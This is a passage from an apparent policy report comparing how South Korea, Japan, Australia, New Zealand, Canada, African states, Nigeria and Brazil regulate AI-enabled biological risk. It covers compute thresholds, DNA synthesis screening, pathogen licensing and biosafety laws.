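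| ESM3, smallest version, estimated | 6.5 × 10²¹ | About 15,000 times |
| RoseTTAFold | At most 3.7 × 10²⁰ | About 270,000 times |

A lower threshold for biological models would cover more of them, but one low enough to include RoseTTAFold would also include a great many university projects, most of them harmless. The United States briefly had a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biological models, in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The published training compute for ESM3 is above that threshold, but the small downloadable version and RoseTTAFold are below it. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) estimates that training RoseTTAFold took eight graphics processors four weeks and would have cost about $10,000.

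Compute is also a weaker indicator of danger for biological models than for language models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute thresholds make sense only where more compute reliably means more risk. It describes this link as uncertain for biological tools, because researchers know less about how they improve with scale. A threshold would treat two protein models alike if they used the same amount of compute, even if one was trained on industrial enzymes and the other on viruses that infect people.

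A better test for design tools would be based on their training data and capabilities. The EU's AI Act leaves some room for this, since the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. *The Case for ESM3* argues that ESM3 belongs in that category. But assessing each tool takes scarce expertise, whereas a compute threshold needs only a number the developer already has.

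### The Synthetic Biology Promotion Act

South Korea's other new law, the Synthetic Biology Promotion Act, deals with biology directly. It took effect on 23 April 2026, a year after it was promulgated. *Co-evolutionary pathways of synthetic biology regulation* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) calls it the world's first standalone law on synthetic biology, the engineering of living things and their components. The paper, written by researchers at a Korean biotechnology research institute and the graduate school of a national university, presents the act as an attempt to design institutions before the technology matures.

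The act mainly promotes synthetic biology. The government will write a five-year plan, designate research hubs, help companies commercialise discoveries and set up a system for sharing research data. It will also build public biofoundries, which are laboratories that use AI and robots to design, build and test organisms quickly. The Asia Business Daily's *Synthetic Biology Promotion Act Enforced* reports that the government may change who gets priority at a biofoundry or waive its fees in an epidemic or a supply crisis.

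The act's safety duties are weaker than its planning duty. According to Shin & Kim's *합성생물학 육성법 공포(2025. 4. 22.) 안내* (2025), a Seoul law firm's summary of the act, the science minister must write the five-year plan but is only allowed, not required, to set research guidelines under Article 25 and run a safety management system under Article 26. The ministry has said it will do both, and it plans to cover biological, environmental and ethical risks in the guidelines and to monitor research institutions. The draft enforcement decree of February 2026 specified what the guidelines must contain and how monitoring should work, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Launch of Synthetic Biology as a National Strategy*. The protection this gives will depend on whether the guidelines cover misuse as well as accidents, and on what happens to institutions that ignore them.

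The act covers making biological components, so a guideline on synthetic DNA would fit within it. But Shin & Kim's summary mentions no requirement that suppliers screen orders or that laboratories buy from suppliers that do. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, written in September 2024, found that no country then required screening, and the search for this report found no later Korean mandate.

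The public biofoundries may be the best place to start screening. Their operators will see both the customer and the design before a machine builds anything, as a DNA supplier does, so the government could make screening a condition of access. Kim and colleagues discuss a similar idea, in which the infrastructure carries out part of the safety management. This condition would not cover private suppliers, but officials would gain practical experience with flagged orders before writing a wider rule.

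### The gap between the two Korean acts

Suppose a small company in Seoul trains a protein design tool on viral data and publishes the weights. The tool would be too small for the AI Basic Act's high-performance rules to apply. The high-impact rules probably wouldn't apply either, unless the company sold the tool for a listed use such as a medical device. The Synthetic Biology Promotion Act might bring the company's research under the ministry's guidelines, if the ministry treats a computer model as synthetic biology and the guidelines extend to private companies.

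If someone uses the tool to design a harmful protein and orders the DNA, neither act clearly requires the supplier to check the order. Korean law becomes much stricter when the customer puts the DNA into a microbe. Under the law on living modified organisms, researchers who develop new microorganisms must get approval from the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency, as *Governing Synthetic Biology* explains. Even harmless microbes need a risk assessment if they lack a recognised species name. South Korea also bans biological weapons and controls dangerous pathogens under separate laws.

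This approval is a check on careful institutions, but a person who means harm is unlikely to apply for it. *Governing Synthetic Biology* argues that repeated approvals would slow a biofoundry, which may run many rounds of experiments in quick succession, and contrasts South Korea with the United States and Britain, which have reformed their rules. The objection is reasonable when the microbes are harmless. But if South Korea loosens the rule before it has earlier controls, such as DNA screening or guidelines for design tools, it will weaken the strongest control it has.

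One ministry administers both new acts, which should make the gap easier to close. The science minister could use the research guidelines to tell developers when to test a design tool for misuse and when to restrict access to it. This would do more to close the gap than amending the AI Basic Act's compute threshold.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the act took full effect that September. It set up an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister, and requires the government to write a basic plan for AI. Companies that develop or use AI have a duty to cooperate with government measures, but the act has no fines or licensing system. One of its principles mentions that people could use AI for crime. When misuse harms people's rights or interests, the government is to study the case and can then offer companies guidance and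 advice.

Officials could therefore investigate a chatbot that had helped someone make a toxin, but the act gives them no power to take it off the market. Much would depend on whether the company was willing to follow their advice. Large Japanese firms have more reason to do so than a foreign developer of an open-weight model, because they need to stay on good terms with the ministries that regulate and fund them.

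Japan's cabinet adopted its first basic plan for AI in December 2025. The stated aim is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and the plan also includes promises of trustworthy AI and a stronger AI safety institute. The government believes Japan has fallen behind in AI, so it will be reluctant to start with prohibitions.

Japan has addressed biological weapons more directly through international work than in its own statute. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including whether their systems make it easier for people outside governments to develop weapons. This is close to a request for uplift testing, but the code sets no threshold for unacceptable uplift.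 Japan's AI guidelines for business refer developers of advanced systems to the Hiroshima principles.

The Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in February 2024, offers more practical help. Its guide to evaluating AI safety, first published that September, lists ten things for evaluators to examine, including fairness, privacy, security, robustness and the control of harmful output. CBRN misuse fits most naturally under the last of these, where evaluators check whether a system withholds information useful for terrorism and other crimes. The guide treats help with weapons mainly as a kind of harmful answer, which makes sense for a public chatbot. But it covers only systems built on language models, not biological design tools. It is also voluntary and doesn't set a biological test result at which a developer should withhold a model.

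### Japan's rules on pathogens, weapons and DNA

Japan is much stricter with dangerous pathogens and toxins than with AI. Its Infectious Diseases Control Law sorts them into four classes. Only government-designated institutions may hold the first class, which includes the Ebola and smallpox viruses. Holding the second, which includes the anthrax bacterium and botulinum toxin, requires a permit. Holders of the third must notify the authorities, and holders of the fourth must meet safety standards. Someone who endangers the public by releasing a first-class pathogen can go to prison for life. A separate 1982 law, which implements the Biological Weapons Convention, bans making, holding or transferring biological weapons.

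These laws would apply to an AI-designed agent once someone had made it, if it was on a list or meant as a weapon. They do not clearly cover a sequence in a computer file or a short piece of synthetic DNA.

Japan's law on modified organisms, the Cartagena Act, also applies only after a laboratory has used a design to make an organism. It covers organisms that result from processing genetic material outside a cell and transferring it into one. In February 2019 the environment ministry and others decided that some gene-edited organisms were outside the act because they contained no foreign genetic material. Kim and colleagues see this as typical of Japan, which adapted to gene editing by reinterpreting an existing law rather than passing a new one.

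Japan could introduce synthesis screening the same way, through official guidance on duties that laboratories and suppliers already have. A search has found no such guidance so far. The Asia Centre for Health Security's unfinished study of gene synthesis rules in Asia may show whether ministries have addressed screening in documents that are harder to find.

### Did Aum Shinrikyo shape the law?

Japan has more experience of biological terrorism than almost any other country. Aum Shinrikyo, a religious cult with money, laboratories and trained scientists, tried to use botulinum toxin and anthrax as weapons in the early 1990s. The attempts failed, and its anthrax came from a vaccine strain that could not cause the disease. The cult then released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

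The timing of Japan's laws suggests that Aum's influence on biological rules was mostly indirect. Japan had already banned biological weapons for eight years when the cult began its biological work, so the problem was detecting that work rather than a gap in the criminal law. Legislators responded quickly to the chemical attack, with a law against sarin and similar substances in April 1995. They did not create the permit system for pathogens until 2006, eleven years later, and it took effect in 2007. By then the United States had suffered the anthrax letters of 2001, and a Japanese counter-terrorism plan of December 2004 had called for tighter control of pathogens. Aum must have made the case for that control easier to accept in Japan.

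People can draw opposite conclusions about AI policy from the cult's failure. Aum had more scientific training than most terrorist groups and still could not make a working biological weapon, which suggests that information alone is not enough. But a knowledgeable adviser might have noticed some of its mistakes. Japan's permit system would now make it harder for such a group to obtain the organisms lawfully, but it does not cover advice from AI. For that, the government relies on AI developers to test their systems voluntarily.

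## Why have Australia, New Zealand and Canada not passed general AI laws, and what covers the biological risk instead?

Canada's AI bill died in parliament in January 2025, and Australia's government dropped its plan for binding AI rules that December. New Zealand chose from the start to rely on existing law. In all three countries, the laws that matter most for biological risk are therefore those on pathogens, genetic engineering and exports. Canada's pathogen law is unusually broad because it covers dangerous agents that are not on any list, including synthetic ones.

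### Australia drops its guardrails

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including risk management, testing and record-keeping, for general-purpose models and for AI in high-risk settings. *National AI Plan*, a summary by the law firm Lander & Rogers, describes the proposals as broadly in line with the EU's approach. The guardrails were not specific to biology, but a developer that had to test a general-purpose model for serious risks could hardly have ignored the risk that it could help someone misuse pathogens.

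The Australian government's National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 abandoned the guardrails. According to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, the plan makes established laws "the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, call this a major reversal. They report that the government argues existing law is sufficient and minor changes can deal with any specific harm it misses.

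The government also had an economic motive, as the plan is meant to attract investment in data centres and build a local AI industry. *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025) reported that the pause gave business what it wanted. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had already called for a pause.

MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, another law firm's summary, lists the laws the government is relying on: privacy, consumer protection, copyright, workplace law, online safety and sector-specific rules. Most of these suit everyday complaints about AI. For example, a company that misleads its customers breaks consumer law even if a chatbot wrote the advertisement. Only the sector-specific rules could do much about pathogens, and they apply to laboratories and exporters rather than AI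 developers.

David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, criticised the plan, saying Australians deserved real protections instead of assurances that existing law was adequate, according to Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails*. Toby Walsh, a prominent AI researcher, also criticised it, warning that the lack of guardrails put young people at risk for the sake of technology companies' profits. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, note that Walsh spoke after the government had also scrapped its proposal for an advisory body of AI experts.

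*AI's National-Security Risks Are Falling Through the Gaps* (2025) argues that existing regulators have most AI risks under control but that nobody is properly responsible for the national security risks, including access to bioweapons capabilities. The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank, published it three months before the plan. It is the criticism closest to the subject of biological weapons, which neither Shoebridge nor Walsh was talking about. The article is harder for the government to answer than Shoebridge's complaint because it accepts that existing law works for ordinary harms.

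### What is left in Australia

The plan's main new institution is an A$30 million AI Safety Institute, which will monitor and test AI systems and share what it learns. It could test a model for biological uplift, but it is not a regulator. In March 2026, Bello y Villarino and Fraser found that the institute was still recruiting staff.

Three older sets of rules deal with biology more directly. The Gene Technology Act of 2000 requires anyone who works with a genetically modified organism to have the right authorisation, and the Gene Technology Regulator decides whether to license riskier work. Like India's 1989 rules, the Act treats an AI-designed gene like any other and applies only once the gene is in an organism.

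The second is the scheme for security-sensitive biological agents, which Australia set up under the National Health Security Act of 2007. Organisations that hold any of a short list of agents, such as the anthrax bacterium or the Ebola virus, must register them and meet standards for storage, transport and staff checks. The rules are strict for listed agents, but an AI-designed agent may not be on the list, as with similar lists in China and India.

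Export controls are the third set of rules that covers biological risk. Australia's control list draws on those of the Australia Group, and the Defence Trade Controls Act of 2012 covers listed technology sent abroad electronically as well as shipped goods. A company that privately supplied a listed technology to a foreign customer would need a permit. Information in the public domain is generally exempt, as it is under India's 2005 weapons act, so the controls are poorly suited to open-weight models.

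### The proposal to regulate DNA instead

While the guardrails were still under discussion, the Australian policy advocate Greg Sadler argued in *AI, bioterrorism and the urgent need for Australian action* (2024) that Australia should control "the supply of the genetic material" rather than the AI. His proposal included revising the rules on importing synthetic DNA. He also called for tighter biosafety rules in laboratories.

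A single rule on DNA is attractive because it would apply whichever model a customer had used, including an open-weight model that no Australian regulator could withdraw. The government would regulate a product that passes through a limited number of companies, and would not have to decide how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous.

Sadler's evidence only partly supports this approach. In the part of his article that Homeland Security Newswire republished, he notes that scientists had used mail-order DNA to make poliovirus by 2002 and horsepox, a relative of smallpox, by 2018. DNA suppliers might be able to stop work like this. He also cites an experiment in which a drug-discovery AI system proposed 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in six hours. He describes the molecules as pathogens, but they were toxic chemicals, so screening DNA orders would not have stopped anyone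 from making them.

He also overstated the American rule that he wanted Australia to copy. He wrote that all DNA manufacturers now had to screen orders going to the United States, but the framework under President Biden's executive order applied to buyers who spent federal research money. He argued that Australia should act partly because President Trump would repeal the order. Trump did, but the White House has since adopted its own screening conditions for federal grants.

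Australia does not seem to have acted on the proposal quickly. In August 2025, The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) was still urging the government to assess its rules on DNA synthesis and finish the mandatory guardrails. It also called for a system for reporting AI incidents, to give officials evidence for later rules. The government abandoned the guardrails four months later. It is unclear whether the government has since reviewed the DNA rules.

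Australia may find it easier to act internationally. After Iraq used chemical weapons in 1984, Australia brought together the countries that became the Australia Group. Uneven export controls had helped Iraq buy what it needed for those weapons. The Strategist reports that the group has already discussed dual-use concerns about AI. Its shared export lists could eventually cover some AI tools, but they would not cover DNA orders within Australia.

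### New Zealand's stalled gene technology bill

New Zealand's government published an AI strategy in July 2025 that favours light regulation under existing law and aims to get more businesses to use AI. Its main biological reform, the Gene Technology Bill introduced in December 2024, would also loosen rules by ending a ban of almost 30 years on using gene technology outside the laboratory. New Zealand Parliament's *Gene Technology Bill* (2026) states that its purpose is to enable the safe use of gene technology and regulated organisms.

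The government based the bill on Australia's Gene Technology Act. A new regulator within the Environmental Protection Authority would manage risks to people and the environment, with controls proportionate to the risk, according to a ministerial statement published by Scoop. The government had expected the system to be running by the end of 2025.

Parliament's health committee needed two extensions, RNZ (2025) reported, and recommended changes to the bill when it reported back on 10 October 2025. By then the bill had lost its majority. McGregor writes in *Divided over DNA* that New Zealand First, a governing coalition party, would not support the bill while it allowed the release of modified organisms into the environment. Three opposition parties also withheld support. ACT, the other coalition partner, backed looser rules but objected to a proposed Māori advisory committee, according to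 the NZ Herald.

In June 2026, *Industry observers warn NZ is lagging behind amidst gene-tech indecision* (O'Neill, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the bill would pass before the November election. The bill was still waiting for its second reading in August. Unfinished bills in New Zealand lapse when parliament is dissolved, but the next parliament can reinstate them.

The dispute has been mostly about farming, the environment and Māori interests, and a party's position on modified grass doesn't require a view on whether AI makes pathogens easier to design. The Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act of 1996 still requires anyone who wants to develop a genetically modified organism to get approval. A second government bill would amend that Act to speed up applications and strengthen enforcement. Parliament gave the committee studying this bill until 16 September 2026 to report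 (New Zealand Parliament, 2026).

In *Governing the code of life*, Sarawagi and Namdeo write that New Zealand is experimenting with screening built into DNA synthesis machines. This would help with benchtop synthesisers, whose users bypass DNA suppliers. But Sarawagi and Namdeo do not say who proposed it, which agency is involved or what law would require it. The Strategist says only that New Zealand was considering more regulation of DNA synthesis services.

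These two mentions show some interest but are not evidence of a legal duty. If the idea depends on the Gene Technology Bill, it has no force until parliament passes the bill. If it is a technical trial, manufacturers can ignore it. New Zealand is also so small that it would have trouble persuading foreign manufacturers to build a special machine for it, so the rule would work better if larger markets adopted it too.

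### Canada's lapsed AI bill

Canada came closest of the three to a general AI law. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have reformed privacy law. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but it left that term to be defined in later regulations. Critics complained that members of parliament could not tell what they were voting to regulate, and that the government had consulted too few people.

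In late 2023 the responsible minister proposed amendments that named seven high-impact areas, including hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for general-purpose systems. A House of Commons committee was still examining the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced on 6 January 2025 that he would resign. Parliament was prorogued the same day, ending the session and every government bill that had not passed.

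The bill therefore lapsed without a final vote. Mark Carney's government had other priorities and did not reintroduce it after the election that spring. Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said soon after his appointment in May 2025 that he would put the technology's economic benefits first and avoid excessive regulation. Canada still had a voluntary code for developers of generative AI, published in 2023, and an AI safety institute, launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years.

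One lost provision could have been useful against biological misuse. The bill would have made it a crime to release an AI system while knowing, or being reckless about whether, it was likely to cause serious physical harm, if the harm then occurred. This offence was not limited to high-impact systems, so it could have applied to a biological design tool. Prosecution would have come too late to prevent that harm, but the threat of it might have made other developers more careful.

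### Canada's pathogen law

Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) requires a licence for almost any activity involving a dangerous pathogen, including making, storing, transferring and importing it. The main provisions have been in force since December 2015 and apply to both companies and universities. *A case study of regulation done well?*, an analysis posted on an online forum, counts about 1,000 licence holders. It estimates a 75% probability that the system is fairly comprehensive and flexible and covers bioengineered agents.

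The statute's definition of a human pathogen supports that judgement, because it includes nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) and proteins as well as whole microbes. An agent qualifies if it is on the government's list or belongs in Risk Groups 2 to 4. These groups range from agents that can cause serious but treatable disease to those, like Ebola, that spread easily and often have no treatment. The Act also covers "any synthetic form" of a pathogen or toxin, and synthesising one counts as producing it.

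Synthetic genetic material is therefore covered if it meets the definition. A complete viral genome able to start an infection would probably qualify. A fragment that someone could combine with others to make a listed virus is less likely to qualify, because it may not be able to cause disease on its own. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Risk Management for Dual-Use Potential in Life Science Research* (2026) gives nucleic acid sequences as an example of biological material that may be unregulated but could still lead to a regulated pathogen. It advises laboratories to consider the danger of misuse anyway, but this advice is not binding.

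The Act's licence requirement also applies only to people who "knowingly" handle a pathogen, so someone who doesn't know what they are handling does not breach it. This protects an honest scientist who gets an unexpected result, but it gives Canadian DNA suppliers less reason to examine their orders. The Act does not expressly require suppliers to screen.

Parliament updated the Act in March 2026, through a budget law. Officials had known for years that it needed work. Reevely (2023), in *Major gaps in Canada's rules for high-security labs, federal experts warned*, obtained a 2022 government presentation which said that the agencies overseeing laboratories lacked the expertise to monitor physical security and cybersecurity. It counted 34 high-end laboratories under construction, renovation or consideration, 31 of them outside direct federal control. The new text makes several changes relevant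 to AI-designed agents and automated laboratories:

| Subject | Before March 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of pathogens and toxins | Minister changed most lists by regulation, after consulting an advisory committee | Minister updates a public registry and receives periodic advice |
| Toxins | Covered only if listed | Unlisted toxins from microbes also covered if they pose at least a moderate risk |
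| Accidental release or suspected infection | Licence holder reports if it has "reason to believe" one has occurred | Licence holder reports if it has reasonable grounds to suspect one |
| Remote access | Lacked specific provisions | Licence holder must list everyone with access, including remote access |

The registry lets officials list a new dangerous biological agent faster. Anyone who holds the agent without permission then has 30 days to dispose of it, hand it to an authorised facility or get a licence. The rule on remote access will matter more as outsiders, or their software agents, run experiments over the internet. Health minister Marjorie Michel also promised the changes would reduce red tape, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada strengthens oversight and security* (2026).

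The penalties are much heavier than those in South Korea's AI law. For most violations that involve toxins or agents above Risk Group 2, the maximum is a C$1 million fine and five years in prison. Someone who deliberately releases a pathogen can go to prison for life if anyone dies or is likely to die.

The agency's guideline is unusually explicit about AI. It warns that algorithms that predict how a pathogen interacts with its host could also help someone design one, and it asks laboratories to consider whether AI would let a person with little training repeat their work. It also recommends computer simulation as a safer substitute for some experiments. A simulation cannot infect a technician, but it creates a new danger if it produces the design for a more harmful virus. The guideline says such work needs suitable security measures and lets the laboratory choose them.

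Canada could probably regulate further without a new statute. The Act lets the cabinet make regulations on the safety and security of any activity it covers. These could set conditions for companies that synthesise or import dangerous genetic material. Requiring those companies to check every order, including harmless ones, would be harder to justify under these powers.

### The same unlisted sequence in three countries

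Suppose a university laboratory uses an AI tool to design a gene and orders the DNA. The gene does not resemble any from a listed agent. The scientists believe it is harmless, but a microbe carrying it can cause serious disease.

In Canada, the scientists would probably not need a licence for the order, because they do not know they are dealing with a pathogen. Once they discover that the modified microbe is dangerous, they must tell the health minister without delay, then dispose of it or transfer it to a licensed facility. If they had known from the start what they were making, making it without a licence would have been a crime, even though the microbe was not on any list.

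A laboratory that already has a research licence might catch the problem earlier, because it had to submit a plan for managing biosecurity risks, including those of dual-use research, to get the licence. A software company or start-up that had never needed a licence would not have had to write such a plan. The guideline suggests that scientists judge an unfamiliar pathogen by its known relatives, but a truly novel design may have no close relatives.

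Australia's scheme for security-sensitive agents would not apply, because the microbe is not on its list. The Gene Technology Act would apply once the scientists put the DNA into a microbe, whether or not they suspected any danger. They would need to work out which type of authorisation the experiment required, and an institutional biosafety committee or the regulator might ask what the gene did. Similarly, New Zealand's 1996 Act requires approval before scientists begin developing the modified microbe.

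Australia and New Zealand are therefore better protected than Canada against an honest mistake, because their genetic engineering rules apply whether or not anyone recognises the hazard. But reviewers could still approve the experiment if the scientists' description sounded harmless. Canada's law is stronger once somebody knows or suspects that the agent is dangerous, because it then covers the agent itself, however it was made.

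The supplier can lawfully fill the order in this example if it has no reason to suspect a weapon. A screening law would require it to check the order, but its software might miss such an unfamiliar sequence. Existing laws are even less likely to apply to the company that made the design tool, since it has handled no pathogen and modified no organism. A general AI law could have required it to test the tool before release, but only if the law covered specialist biological models as well as chatbots.

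## What exists in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East?

Few governments in these regions link AI to biological weapons in their own policies. NTI's *Risky Business* reports a survey of 141 countries in the Global South, a loose term for poorer and emerging economies. Only 27% had a national AI strategy, and none of those strategies addressed biosecurity.

The survey probably dates from 2024, because the undated article treats President Biden's executive order on AI as current policy and the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as a future event. NTI doesn't explain there how it chose the countries or what counted as addressing biosecurity, so the "none" is hard to check. Only about 38 of the 141 countries (27%) had a strategy in which biosecurity could appear. The survey does not cover pathogen laws, which several of these countries have.

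Governments have since published more AI policies. A later global index, summarised in EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, found a national AI policy or equivalent in 73 of 135 countries (54%). That sample includes rich countries, so the difference between 27% and 54% doesn't measure growth. The index also found that 164 of 215 recent AI frameworks were non-binding. Such counts may be incomplete. *Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, warns that its own database may have gaps because some countries and organisations are less transparent. The counts also don't show whether any of the policies cover pathogens.

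Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which names biotechnology as an area where advanced AI could cause serious harm.

### The African Union and Africa CDC

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, is mainly a plan for development. It encourages the union's 55 members to build skills, data and computing capacity, attract investment and manage AI's risks. Each member has to write its own laws. NTI noted that an earlier African Union draft policy left out AI-related biosecurity risks.

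The union deals with pathogens separately, through its public health agency, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC). The agency launched a biosafety and biosecurity initiative in 2019. Masuku (2025), in a presentation for Africa CDC, lists the priorities of its plan for 2021 to 2025:

- develop a legal framework for the continent;
- set up regional and continental working groups;
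- train and certify biosafety and biosecurity experts;
- regulate and certify institutions that handle high-risk pathogens;
- strengthen national public health institutes and reference laboratories.

The legal framework is a model for national laws and has no force in a country until that country writes it into its own law. Heads of state endorsed it at their July 2022 summit, according to *Building a Safer Africa Starts with Biosafety and Biosecurity*, from the African Society for Laboratory Medicine (ASLM), which works with Africa CDC. ASLM's *Zimbabwe Joins Continental Effort to Strengthen Biosafety and Biosecurity Legal Frameworks* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Zimbabwe became the sixth member state to begin writing it into law, after Zambia, Lesotho, Sierra Leone, Burkina Faso and Botswana. Zimbabwe's first step was a workshop, so it may still be a long way from a statute that inspectors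 can enforce.

The certification scheme could be more useful against AI-enabled biological risk. Africa CDC's *Africa charts new biosafety and biosecurity strategy to tackle cross-border threats* lists it among the initiative's main results, along with five regional working groups. A DNA supplier in Europe or Asia may know nothing about a laboratory in Lusaka that orders part of a dangerous virus. If the supplier could check whether the laboratory was certified, it could verify the customer more easily, even without a screening law in Zambia. But many honest customers will never need a certificate because they don't handle dangerous agents.

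### Missing laws, weak enforcement and other priorities

One cause of Africa's gaps is that some countries lack a suitable law. By April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members had not begun to adopt the model framework, although some, including Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, already had their own biosafety laws.

Other countries have rules but too few people and laboratories to apply them. Africa CDC's *Development of a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy* (2022) cites evidence of limited biosafety and biosecurity capacity across African Union members. Much of the money to improve that capacity comes from abroad. Global Partnership's *SIMBA driving force to advance continental biosafety and biosecurity* says that an initiative of the G7-led partnership against weapons of mass destruction, supported largely by Canada, has driven most of the Africa CDC programme since 2018. Foreign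 money has paid for a model law and staff training faster than most health ministries could have managed alone, but a government that depends on it may lose its inspectors when a donor changes priorities. The affordable compliance service proposed in India would also need a source of funding.

Weak systems for preventing deliberate biological events are common well beyond Africa. NTI says that 178 countries score below 50 out of 100 on this measure.

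A government may also decide that other health threats matter more. In August 2024 Africa CDC declared mpox a continental public health emergency, and a health minister facing an outbreak has reason to buy vaccines and tests before hiring someone to evaluate AI models. Spending on outbreaks also helps with biosecurity, because the same laboratories would have to detect a deliberate attack. NTI acknowledges that developers in the Global North make most AI models, and it urges poorer countries to press for risk assessments in the Global North.

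The evidence that governments deliberately left biosecurity out of their AI strategies is weaker than the evidence that they lack laws or have limited capacity. Officials may have weighed the risk and ranked it low, or nobody may have raised it. An oversight would be easier to correct than a deliberate choice.

### Nigeria's biosafety agency

Nigeria's National Biosafety Management Agency regulates genetically modified organisms and can close laboratories. The National Assembly created it through the *National Biosafety Management Agency Act, 2015*. Anyone who wants to import or export these organisms, or use them in a laboratory, needs the agency's approval. Applications for imports, exports and field trials must arrive at least 270 days in advance.

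The agency's staff, accompanied by a law enforcement officer, can enter a laboratory, copy its documents, seize modified organisms and seal the building. Someone who works with such organisms without approval faces a fine of at least 2.5 million naira, at least five years in prison, or both. The minimum fine was worth more than $12,000 in 2015 but about $2,000 in 2026, because the naira has fallen.

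The *National Biosafety Management Agency (Amendment) Act, 2019* extended Nigeria's biosafety system. It required the agency to "put in place measures to ensure Bio-Security" and banned, without the agency's approval, gene editing, synthetic biology and gene drives (genetic changes built to spread through a wild population). EnviroNews Nigeria's *Buhari assents to biosafety amendment bill amid commendation* quotes a promise to police these technologies so that Nigeria would not become a dumping ground for unsafe products. This suggests supporters were thinking mostly about product safety.

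Even so, the amendment defines synthetic biology broadly, including "the redesign of existing natural biological systems" without mentioning a laboratory. Read literally, it would require a scientist in Lagos to get approval before using an AI tool to redesign a virus, even if she never made the virus. The agency would find this hard to apply, because an inspector would have little to seize from a project on a laptop and the rest of the Act is about organisms, premises and shipments. China's Biosecurity Law is less clear about whether such design work needs approval.

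The definition also fits AI developers and DNA suppliers poorly. A company that publishes a design tool has not redesigned anything itself, and a fragment of synthetic DNA is not an organism. The Act does not expressly require suppliers to screen orders, but the agency's board can make regulations to carry out the Act. The board could use the new biosecurity duty to require Nigerian laboratories to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen, although someone might challenge that reading of the duty in court.

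The board is a weak point. *A Bill for an Act to Amend the National Biosafety Management Agency* (2020), by the Nigerian environmental group HOMEF, objects that the National Biotechnology Development Agency, which promotes the technology, has a seat on the board that regulates it. HOMEF's concern is modified crops, but a regulator reluctant to slow biotechnology would be as much of a problem for dual-use research. The Act also gives seats to customs and the health ministry but none to the police, the defence ministry or an intelligence service. That made sense for a crop regulator, but lawmakers did not change it when they added biosecurity.

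### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, is still not law. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). A special committee of the Chamber held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

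The bill has since stalled. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported in June that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had postponed the vote until he could reach an agreement with the Senate. By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026). On 5 November the committee was still waiting for its lead deputy to submit an opinion, and the Chamber had set no date for a vote, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (The Rio Times, 2026).

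Any change by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate. Most of the law would take effect only 730 days after publication, so even if Congress finished by the end of 2026, developers would not have to meet most of its duties until about the end of 2028.

Brazil's AI bill sorts systems by their effects on human life and fundamental rights, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). El Venezolano News' *En qué consiste la ley preventiva sobre la IA que debaten* lists banned uses that include government social scoring, predicting who will commit crimes, child sexual abuse material, and autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Nothing on that list concerns biology, and the weapons ban would not cover a chatbot that explains how to make a toxin, because the chatbot does not select a target.

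The high-risk category focuses on uses such as hiring, education and medical diagnosis, where an AI system's output can affect someone's rights or health. A protein design tool sold to drug companies would not obviously belong there. Both categories depend heavily on a system's intended purpose, but developers usually don't intend biological misuse.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of Brazilian digital rights groups, criticises a related weakness in Article 13, which contains the bans. One ban applies only to systems made "with the purpose of" causing certain harms, and the coalition wants those words removed because intent is subjective and hard to prove. Its complaint isn't about biology, but a ban on biological misuse with the same wording wouldn't apply to a developer who published a dangerous model in good faith.

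The bill's treatment of systemic risk is more promising. FIEMG (2025), an industry federation in the state of Minas Gerais, points to a principle that covers systemic risks from both intended and unintended uses. The Senate text also sets separate duties for general-purpose models that may pose such risks. A regulator could interpret these duties to include tests for biological uplift, but it would have to say so explicitly for developers to know what to test. The duties probably wouldn't cover specialist design tools.

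### Brazil's biosafety law

Brazil's Biosafety Law of 2005 has some of the legal force that the country's AI bill lacks. An institution needs a certificate from CTNBio, the national biosafety commission, before it works with genetically modified organisms, and it must have an internal biosafety committee. Individuals may not do this work independently. Producing, storing or selling a modified organism without authorisation is punishable by up to two years in prison.

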